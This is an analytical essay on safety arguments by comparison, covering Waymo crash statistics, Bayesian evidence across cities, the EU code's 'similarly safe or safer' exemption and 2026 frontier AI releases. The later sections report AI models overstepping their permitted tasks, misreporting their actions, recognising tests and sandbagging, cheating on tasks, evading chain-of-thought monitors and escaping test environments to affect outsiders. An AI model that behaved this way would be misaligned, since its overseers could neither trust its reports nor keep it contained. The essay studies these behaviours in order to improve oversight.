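Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less common, and those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82% less common. Waymo employees wrote the study, but they took the crash data from reports that federal regulators require, so outsiders can check much of the comparison. In a joint study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

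The evidence is strong for injuries on city streets and weaker for serious injuries, where the true reduction could be as low as 39%. Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars reduce them. A fleet with the average American death rate would have about a 54% chance of driving 56.7 million miles without a death. Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, and even over that distance the average fleet would have about a 25% chance of no deaths. The average rate is a rough benchmark for these miles because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo's cars have also been in fatal crashes that other people caused. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Including or excluding such a crash changes the comparison a lot when only about one death is expected.

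### What Waymo carried over

The 56.7 million miles come from several cities and many software releases. Each release could restart the count under Daniels and Tudor's strict rule. An assessor who pools the miles learns how well the company's cars have driven on average under its system for checking releases. The next release gets credit from that record only if the system keeps working.

When Waymo entered San Francisco, it supplemented its Phoenix record with local testing. It tested with safety drivers, gave employees driverless rides in 2022, and began charging the public for them in August 2023, after the state approved. Waymo has similarly argued that experience transfers between hardware generations. When it announced its sixth-generation system in 2024, with 13 cameras instead of 29, it expected experience with earlier generations to halve the time before the new cars could drive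 without a safety driver. The new cars began driverless operation in early 2026, so the published crash study provides no direct evidence about them.

It provides just as little evidence about motorways, which Waymo opened to public riders only in November 2025. The cars meet fewer pedestrians and junctions there, but crashes happen at higher speed.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times in the autumn of 2025 when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Some of these incidents came after a software update meant to solve the problem, and Waymo issued a recall in December. No child was hurt in those incidents, so a company that looked only at injury rates would have missed a fault that could kill a child.

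That same month a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. Statistics that treat every mile as an independent trial don't account for the risk of one event affecting much of the fleet at once, as this one did. That is a good reason for California to require reports of stuck vehicles.

California's rules specify how much testing a company must repeat when it changes its operating conditions. A light-vehicle company with a permit needs an updated safety case and 25,000 new test miles across the intended conditions, half of what each original test stage requires. A heavy-truck company applying for its first permit can drive up to 80% of each stage's 500,000 miles in other states if it submits the same reports for those miles. The text of the rules includes no calculation to support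 either the halved mileage or the 80% limit.

### A car that moves from city A to city B

Salako and colleagues calculate how large such a discount could be for a car that has driven in city A and whose maker wants to use it in city B. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the car will have no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles in B, which is roughly the rate for human drivers. The maker's engineering goal is one per 10 billion miles, a rate 100 times lower, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal in each city.

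Take city B alone first. The method is the conservative Bayesian inference described for reactor protection systems, so the other 10% goes to the most awkward possibility, a car that only just misses the requirement. After n miles without a fatal event, the confidence that the car is good enough is

0.9e^(−n/10^10) / [0.9e^(−n/10^10) + 0.1e^(−n/10^8)].

Confidence reaches 95% at about 75.5 million miles by this calculation, while the 3/p rule requires 300 million. The difference comes from the assessor's initial 90% confidence, which did not come from road testing on this scale.

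Suppose the assessor is also 95% confident that the car will do no worse in B than in A. In one version of the model, the worst case that fits these beliefs has four parts.

| Possibility | Probability before driving | Fatal events in A | Fatal events in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent in both cities | 85% | 1 per 10 billion miles | 1 per 10 billion miles |
| Nearly perfect in A, inadequate in B | 5% | 1 per 10^15 miles | 1 per 100 million miles |
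| Inadequate in both | 5% | 1 per 100 million miles | 1 per 100 million miles |
| Hopeless in A, excellent in B | 5% | 1 every mile | 1 per 10 billion miles |

The first safe mile in A rules out the last possibility, in which the car was excellent in B. Confidence in B therefore drops from 90% to 85/95, or about 89.5%, and the maker has to drive farther in B than if it had never driven in A.

Further driving in A lowers the probability that the car is inadequate in both cities. After about 12 million miles, this gain outweighs the initial loss. The following figures come from putting the same beliefs into the paper's formula.

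| Miles in A without a fatal event | Worst-case confidence in B before driving there | Miles then needed in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 75.5 million |
| A few | 89.5% | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 92.0% | 51 million |
| 460 million | 94.1% | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 93.9% | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 86.2% | 112 million |

Beyond 460 million miles, confidence in B starts to fall, for the same reason as with the reactor software. An excellent car would have a fatal event every 10 billion miles on average, so a very long record with no fatal events makes it slightly more likely that the car is nearly perfect rather than excellent, and in the worst case a nearly perfect car is inadequate in B. In two other versions of the model, confidence peaks at 475 million and 529 million miles.

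The smallest number of miles in the last column is nearly 700 times California's 25,000 test miles, so those test miles cannot establish a death rate in a new city. The DMV does not rely on them alone, since it also reviews a safety case and can restrict the fleet.

The answer also depends heavily on the confidence that B is no harder than A. If that confidence is 99% instead of 95%, about 91 million safe miles in A are enough, and the car needs no test miles in B. If it is 80%, the car needs at least 87 million miles in B, however far it has driven in A. A regulator who accepts the model should therefore devote much of the review to whether that confidence is justified. Under the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, a maker would need 18 earlier moves to new cities, all without a loss of safety, to justify 95% confidence.

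### Is the fall in confidence an artefact?

The stated beliefs leave out an assumption most engineers would accept, that a car that drives very well in one city is unlikely to be inadequate in the next. The assessor gave a 5% chance that the car would perform worse in B than in A without saying when that would happen, so the calculation assigns all of that 5% to cases where the car is nearly perfect in A. Confidence falls early on for a similar reason, because nothing ruled out a car that is very poor in A and excellent in B.

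A critic can reasonably say that the strange results come from the worst-case method and reveal little about cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis that linked performance in the two cities would usually give more credit to a longer record in A. In the example, credit also falls too slowly after 460 million miles to matter much. A maker would need about 6.4 billion safe miles in A before its record there became worse than no record.

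Salako and colleagues suggest that such results may come from an omitted belief, but also that the assessor may have made a mistake in turning the evidence into probabilities, or that the absurd case may be the extreme end of a range of plausible ones. In that last case, the assessor cannot discard it just because the conclusion is unwelcome. One version of their model partly addresses the problem by requiring the same 95% confidence in each of three ranges of performance in A. This cuts the minimum distance in B from 17 million to about 11 million miles but does not prevent the eventual fall.

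An automated car's success in one city may depend partly on tuning that doesn't carry over to another. Engineers who spend years adapting a car to the wide, dry streets of Phoenix may make it perform very well there, but it may then do badly in snow. To rule this out, a maker could publish injury-crash rates for each city in the order it entered them, including the first months of service. Injuries are common enough to show whether success in one city has usually carried over to the next, although the same pattern might not hold for deaths.

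## The EU code for general-purpose AI: lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model

An AI developer can argue, much as a carmaker entering a new city can, that its next model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed its assessment. The European Union has written rules for this argument as it applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products.

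The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about what these duties mean in practice.

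The European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to fill in the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission's web page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta had not signed by July 2026.

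CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company following the code complies with the Act. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Under that chapter, a provider identifies the systemic risks of each new model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model for each risk, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with criteria it set in advance. The provider may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office,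 the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

### The conditions for a comparison

A provider can reduce this work by comparing its new model with a safe reference model, separately for each systemic risk. The reference model must meet three conditions.

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
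2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, safety measures, and access to tools and other resources. The chapter assumes this for the provider's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the provider has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

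The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more.

1. After identifying the model's risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which harm could occur.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant light-weight benchmark. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
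3. No known difference between the models, in architecture or safety measures for example, could reasonably be foreseen to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

### Which duties become lighter

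| Duty | What it normally involves | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Qualified independent evaluators test the model | Ends for each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Outside access after release | Independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safety measures | Ends for each risk on which the model qualifies |
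| Regular updates to the AI Office | A new Model Report at least every six months for the provider's most capable models | Ends if the model qualifies on every risk the provider has identified |
| Published summary of the Model Report | A public version, where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires one | Ends |
| Published summary of the provider's safety framework | A public version of its general policy, where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires one | Ends if all the provider's models qualify |

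External evaluation matters most, because it is the only step before release that requires independent testing of the model. A provider is also exempt from this duty if it searches early and still cannot find qualified evaluators, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks.

The provider must still identify risks, test the model itself, apply safety measures and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a first Model Report that justifies its use of the rule.

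METR, which evaluates AI models, drafted the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a sample policy for companies that want to follow the code. It would let a company run lighter internal evaluations on a qualifying model, mainly to confirm that the model stays within known limits. The chapter does not list lighter internal testing among the reductions, so a company that copied this wording might claim more than the code offers. METR warns that its draft may not fully follow the code.

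### What ends the exemption

If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. The chapter does not require the provider to withdraw the newer model in the meantime, unless its risks are no longer acceptable.

The six months do not apply when the newer model itself changes. If a provider gives its model new tools or more computing power, its original reasons for calling the risks acceptable may no longer hold. If they don't, the provider must update the Model Report and finish a full assessment before it releases the change.

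An accident can also end the exemption. Serious incidents and near misses are grounds for updating a Model Report, even when they involve only a similar model. The chapter counts safe reference models as similar models, so a serious incident or near miss involving a reference model should prompt a review of every model that relies on it.

### Two invented models

Suppose a provider has fully assessed a model and sent its report to the AI Office. The provider now has two new models. One is a smaller model that it trained to imitate the assessed one. The other is a more capable successor that the provider says is better aligned, meaning more likely to do what its developers intend.

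| Test | Assessed model | Smaller model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks solved | 60% | 42% | 78% |
| Questions about dangerous viruses answered correctly | 55% | 38% | 63% |
| Tasks in which the model deceives its supervisor | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful requests refused when users try to get round the safeguards | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The smaller model probably qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons if the provider offers it in the same way as the assessed model, with the same tools and safeguards. It might not qualify if the provider published its parameters for anyone to download. Users could then remove the safeguards, which is a materially different scenario if the assessed model runs only on the provider's computers.

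The successor does not qualify for either risk, because its capability scores have risen by far more than a minor amount. Its better results on deception and refusals cannot make up for that. It might still qualify for harmful manipulation if it is no more persuasive than the assessed model and nothing else about it raises that risk.

Under this rule, a provider therefore gets credit for not adding risk, but almost none for strengthening safeguards. Stronger safeguards could help only in a borderline case, by supporting a claim that a minor gain in capability does not matter. Weaker capabilities may, however, offset weaker safeguards. If the smaller model refused only 90% of harmful requests, its provider could argue that the overall risk had not risen because the model was less capable.

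In the full assessment, the provider may use stronger safeguards to show that the successor's risks are acceptable. It must test how well those safeguards withstand attack, and it must report the risks with and without them.

The strict comparison seems reasonable because a provider that fails it can still release its model after a full assessment, so refusing credit need not keep a safer model from users. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, which is short compared with the five years of follow-up that a hip implant needed.

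### Can benchmarks show that two models are similar?

Benchmark scores are imprecise. Suppose the reference model and a new one each attempt 200 hacking tasks, and each solves 100. If the two results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their true success rates is

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ ±0.098.

The new model could be almost ten percentage points better or worse than the reference. To be 95% confident that it is no better, the provider would need it to solve about 17 fewer tasks than the reference. A smaller model may easily score that low, but one exactly as capable as the reference usually will not.

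The chapter does not specify how strict the comparison should be. It allows scores that are equal within a negligible margin of error, but also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors, and it gives no number for either margin. A provider could reduce this conflict by using more benchmark tasks, though that would make the benchmarks less light-weight.

A benchmark can also be too easy. If both models solve 99% of the tasks, the new one may be far more capable without scoring any higher. Requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks helps only if providers replace them as models improve. METR notes that benchmark scores don't map clearly to a model's capacity for real-world harm, so even a precise score on a hard benchmark may reveal little about danger. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, could also deliberately do badly and look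 less capable than it is. The chapter treats this as a form of deception that evaluators must try to minimize.

Capability scores are an especially incomplete measure of loss-of-control risk, because that risk depends partly on what a model tends to do. A smaller model could score lower on every capability benchmark and still be more likely to ignore instructions.

The third condition covers such tendencies, but only if the difference is known. A provider that has not looked for a change in behaviour can therefore meet it more easily than one that has looked and found it. Under French railway guidance, by contrast, the applicant should identify every difference from the reference system. External evaluators might find what an AI provider missed, but a provider that claims the EU exemption does not have to bring them in. Because differences can go unnoticed, the exemption is easier to defend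 for a model that is well below its reference than for one that only matches it.

### Short records and chains of models

The code sets no minimum period of use for the reference model. A provider could assess a model, submit the report and use that model as a reference almost immediately, before anyone outside the company had much experience with it. The condition that there be no other grounds for concern is easy to meet when problems have had no time to appear.

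Models from before 10 July 2025 now have a longer record, but the rule does not require them to have had a full assessment. American medical-device law made a similar exception for products already on sale in 1976. The EU exception is narrower, because a new model can rely on an old one only if it is hardly more capable. The most advanced models when the code appeared included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, so a reference model from that period cannot help a provider whose new model is much more powerful.

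The chapter seems to bar a model that used the exemption from becoming the reference for another, though it has no explicit rule against it. It requires a newer reference to have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere it describes exempt models as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment. This reading would prevent long chains like those behind some hip implants. If chains were possible, capability gains that a provider dismissed as minor could add up, as small increases in risk can along a chain of medical devices.

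### Who checks the provider's judgement

The provider decides whether its model qualifies. The AI Office receives the justification but does not have to approve it before release. The justification may even arrive after release, because the Office can let a provider acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the provider must send an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable, but it can leave the detailed case for similarity to the full report.

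Outsiders may never learn that a provider has used the rule, since a qualifying model needs no published summary. CSET criticized the limits on publication in general for significantly reducing public scrutiny. It also noted that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, although setting the criteria in advance makes it harder to relax them just before a release. This criticism applies to the reference model too, because if a provider accepted too much risk in that model, the comparison would allow the same level of risk in the next.

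Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the chapter over nine months, in several drafts, with comments from providers, civil society and other experts. They justify lighter duties on grounds of proportionality, meaning that scrutiny should match the risk and providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs do not discuss the exemption, but they describe a problem that it could ease. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. Many would be less capable than the leading models, and a full external evaluation of each would take up the time of scarce experts.

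The chairs and vice-chairs also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. An exemption that depends on the provider's own judgement is another reason for the office to have enough staff to question that judgement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to act early, as saying that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

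The office sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The exemption reduces the duties on external evaluations and monitoring, so a provider that had relied on it would probably have had to explain why. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers.

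By then the Commission could ask about a serious incident in July, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If a provider had been using a model involved in such an incident as its reference for cyberattacks or loss of control, it would have had strong reason to stop using it that way.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Such testing would be especially useful for exempt models, which no independent evaluator has to test.

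In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims such as evaluation results.

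The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A provider that knows its own model is harder to monitor should have difficulty calling it similarly safe, even if it scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks.

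## Frontier AI models in 2026: safety claims that rest on untested evidence

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Each developer chose the tests, set the standard and decided whether its own model met it.

### What supported the release of Claude Opus 5.5

In a system card, a developer describes its tests of a new model and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 relies on four kinds of evidence that deserve different amounts of credit: direct tests of the model, comparisons with older models, the judgement of Anthropic's staff and some outside checks.

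The direct tests gave mixed results, so a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 is safer needs to specify in which respect. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. It was also much less likely than recent models to overstep its limits. Anthropic also tested it as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. In that test, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but it also helped with legitimate security work most often, so it may refuse less of everything. In long conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

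For the gravest risks, Anthropic relied heavily on comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before Opus 5.5. It distinguishes models that could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon (CB-1) from models that could help create a new one (CB-2). It treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 only, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 was level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly ahead in AI research, and matched or beat it on every hacking test in the card.

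Staff then had to judge what the results meant, because a score alone can't establish whether a model can replace a scarce human expert. They also gave a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. For this rating they referred to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), written in August, in which Anthropic gives four arguments that it has not missed any severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. The arguments are based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests.

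Anthropic lists several limits of this analysis. Models might change suddenly as they grow, which would undermine the argument from earlier models. They might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would undermine the tests. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this is not an independent opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Outside checks covered only part of this. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not verify that the model stayed below any of Anthropic's thresholds, and it did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary of its findings, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off. A firm called Frontier Design also tested the model. The headline of Key4biz's *Anthropic rilascia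 il primo modello approvato da soggetti esterni* describes the model as approved by outsiders, but the article explains that the tests were neither a certification nor an independent authorisation.

Anthropic also limited what the public could do with the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic planned to give verified security professionals wider access. These limits resemble a conditional approval, except that Anthropic set the conditions itself. They also make the release less dependent on the claim that Opus 5.5 cannot develop new kinds of attack. The software that recognises and reroutes dangerous requests must still work, and Anthropic set it to err on the side of caution for now.

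### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

Far less is public about the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra. Most of the public information comes from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Other outlets repeated her account.

OpenAI ran the direct tests internally. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and that it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It also did worse in two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* could not identify because the Journal had not named them. The final step was a judgement that the model, in Jain's words, "didn't quite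 meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. None of these accounts mentions an outside check.

This evidence is thinner than Anthropic's, but it may be enough for the decision it supported. If a model deceives its testers even when it could have recognised the test, the failure is still evidence that the model is unsafe. A clean result is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. The FAA drew the same distinction between failures and clean results after the 737's engine shutdowns.

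The shelved model also weakens the assumption that a newer version is at least as safe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that developers had improved the model by making it less likely to give up when a task became hard. Persistence and overstepping may be related, since a model that keeps trying will meet more obstacles that it should leave alone. OpenAI has not said whether persistence caused the overstepping.

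### When a model recognises the test

A behavioural test is informative only if the model behaves similarly when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. The model's rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%.

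But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this evaluation awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

The effect of such a figure depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without misbehaving, recognises 20.6% of them and always behaves well in those. If the recognised tests are a random selection, about 2,380 remain, and the 3/p rule gives a bound of

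3 / 2,380 ≈ 1 in 790,

instead of 1 in 1,000. That is a small loss. But a scenario that tempts a model to deceive someone may look more contrived than ordinary work, so the model may recognise exactly the tests that matter. In that case the 3,000 clean results could be worth almost nothing. The model may also recognise tests without mentioning it.

Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and run the tests again. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that doing so modestly increased some misaligned behaviour in that model. The small increase is reassuring if the method removed most of the awareness, but the result alone doesn't show that it did.

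Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both investigated an incident involving Claude Mythos 5 and found that model the most aggressive they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed in October 2026 about why newer models behaved better. Better training and better recognition of tests would both lower misbehaviour scores, but only better training would make the models safer in use.

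Cheating also complicates tests of what a model can do. A model that exploits a flaw in a task may get the right answer without having the ability the task was meant to measure. When METR (2026) measured how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

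An AI developer could check its tests much as the AP600's engineers checked their computer models, by recording how often a model misbehaves in a test and comparing that with how often it misbehaves in a sample of its real work. Building tests from real tasks is a step towards this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

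### Counting flags when the monitor sees less

Those flags come from a monitoring system, so their number depends on how much the system detects. OpenAI reported in the same document that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers search this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating.

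Suppose Sol and Astra each misbehave 1,000 times, and the monitor catches 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's. Sol receives 800 flags and Astra 400, so the flag count halves even though the behaviour has not improved.

These percentages are invented, and the real gap may be much smaller. OpenAI monitors a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and many harmful actions are visible whatever the model writes. OpenAI also stresses that its worst findings came from experiments in which it instructed Astra to evade the monitors. Astra could then deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Without those instructions, it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did.

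That is a reasonable defence, but it partly relies on the instruments that have become less sensitive. To support the claim that misbehaviour has halved, OpenAI would need to plant a known number of misdeeds in each model's records and count how many the monitor detects. If the monitor detects the same share for both models, comparing their flags is sound. OpenAI itself concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

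### Agents that left the test

Testers also make assumptions about the surroundings. In 2026 several agents affected real people and organisations during exercises that were meant to be harmless.

AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected outsiders. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on publicly available models were off. Isolation therefore depended on the model staying within the task, and nobody had established that it would.

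The July break-in at Hugging Face was different because a technical barrier failed as well. Free Press Journal describes two OpenAI models escaping containment and reaching the open internet. Another OpenAI model accessed a database in Australia's health system, and NDTV Profit mentions others that entered government websites in ways researchers said they should not have.

In these cases, people assumed that isolation depended only on the test environment, but it also depended on what the agent was able and inclined to do. As agents become more capable, an earlier agent's failure to escape is weaker evidence that the barrier will hold. Boeing made a similar mistake when it relied on the nail test of the 787 battery. An evaluator can instead test the barrier separately, assume that the model will try to cross it, and make sure that one barrier's failure does not expose outsiders.

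The 9 failures in 43 runs show that the behaviour can occur, which is useful to know, but they do not give a rate for ordinary use. Ordinary users do not set such tasks, and the version they get has safeguards. Even for this exercise, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 11% to 35%.

The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its risk assessment. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied partly on an earlier finding that Claude Fable 5 posed a "very low" alignment risk. By September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk from Anthropic's models as "low", so the July verdict on Opus 5 needed review.

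### Judging a system safe because a similar one was

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include arguments by analogy among the kinds of reasoning a safety case can use. In a hospital, for example, a new tool might be judged safe because a similar tool was safe in a similar setting. They consider comparison hard to avoid with AI because there is often no agreed correct answer to test against, and the existing system may never have had a formal safety assessment.

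The argument fails if the two tools differ in something that affects harm, and the difference may lie outside the software. Suppose an AI tool summarises patients' records, makes a dangerous mistake in 1 summary in 1,000, and doctors catch 90% of the mistakes. One summary in 10,000 then misleads a doctor. A new tool makes half as many mistakes, but it writes so convincingly that doctors catch only 60%. Now

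(1 / 2,000) × 0.4 = 1 / 5,000

summaries mislead a doctor, twice as many as before. A comparison of the two programs alone would have favoured the new one.

The analogy also fails if the first tool was never shown to be safe, or if its good record is just a lack of reported harm. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. A hospital's tool can therefore change without the hospital deciding to change it, and the hospital might then defend the tool by analogy with a version that no longer exists.

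A good analogy between two systems needs a list of the ways the first could cause harm, a reason each was acceptable, and evidence that the same reason applies to the second. Anthropic's argument about CB-2 partly meets this standard. Anthropic named weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 and checked whether Opus 5.5 still had them, which is better than observing that the two models had similar scores. The argument would be stronger if outsiders could check that those weaknesses prevent a model from helping to create a new weapon.

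When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5, it decided that the model had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and then compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. As with hip implants, modest differences between successive designs can add up to a large one, and comparing a new model with an earlier one does not remove the uncertainty about the earlier one. Anthropic does run new tests on each model, which limits the accumulation as long as the tests can still detect a difference.

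Mowshowitz found this use of comparison broadly reasonable, with reservations. In *Claude Opus 5*, he complained that models already scored near the maximum on Anthropic's autonomy tests and that the company was relying on general impressions instead. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he warned that a developer might keep a powerful model off the market because it is dangerous, then cite that model to argue that a slightly weaker one adds little risk and needs no extra precautions. He did not think Anthropic had done this. He also objected that Anthropic had made its threshold for biological weapons harder to reach and called the change a clarification. If the threshold changes, two models can receive the same verdict for different reasons.

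### A large record that quickly becomes outdated

A popular AI model builds up operating experience faster than any aircraft. Suppose people give a new model 10 million tasks a day. By the 3/p rule, the developer could show with 95% confidence that a certain failure happens less than once in a million tasks after

3,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.3 days,

or about seven hours. Showing that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion tasks would take 300 days. If the true rate were one in a billion, the developer could expect a catastrophe every 100 days.

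Models do not stay current for that long. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with two more GPT-6 models in the same month and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for the next month. In the 21 days between Anthropic's September releases, the imaginary model would have completed 210 million tasks. That supports a bound of about one failure in 70 million if every task was independent and somebody noticed every failure, but neither is likely. A fault in the model can affect millions of conversations at once, and if someone gets help with a biological weapon, the harm may not appear for months.

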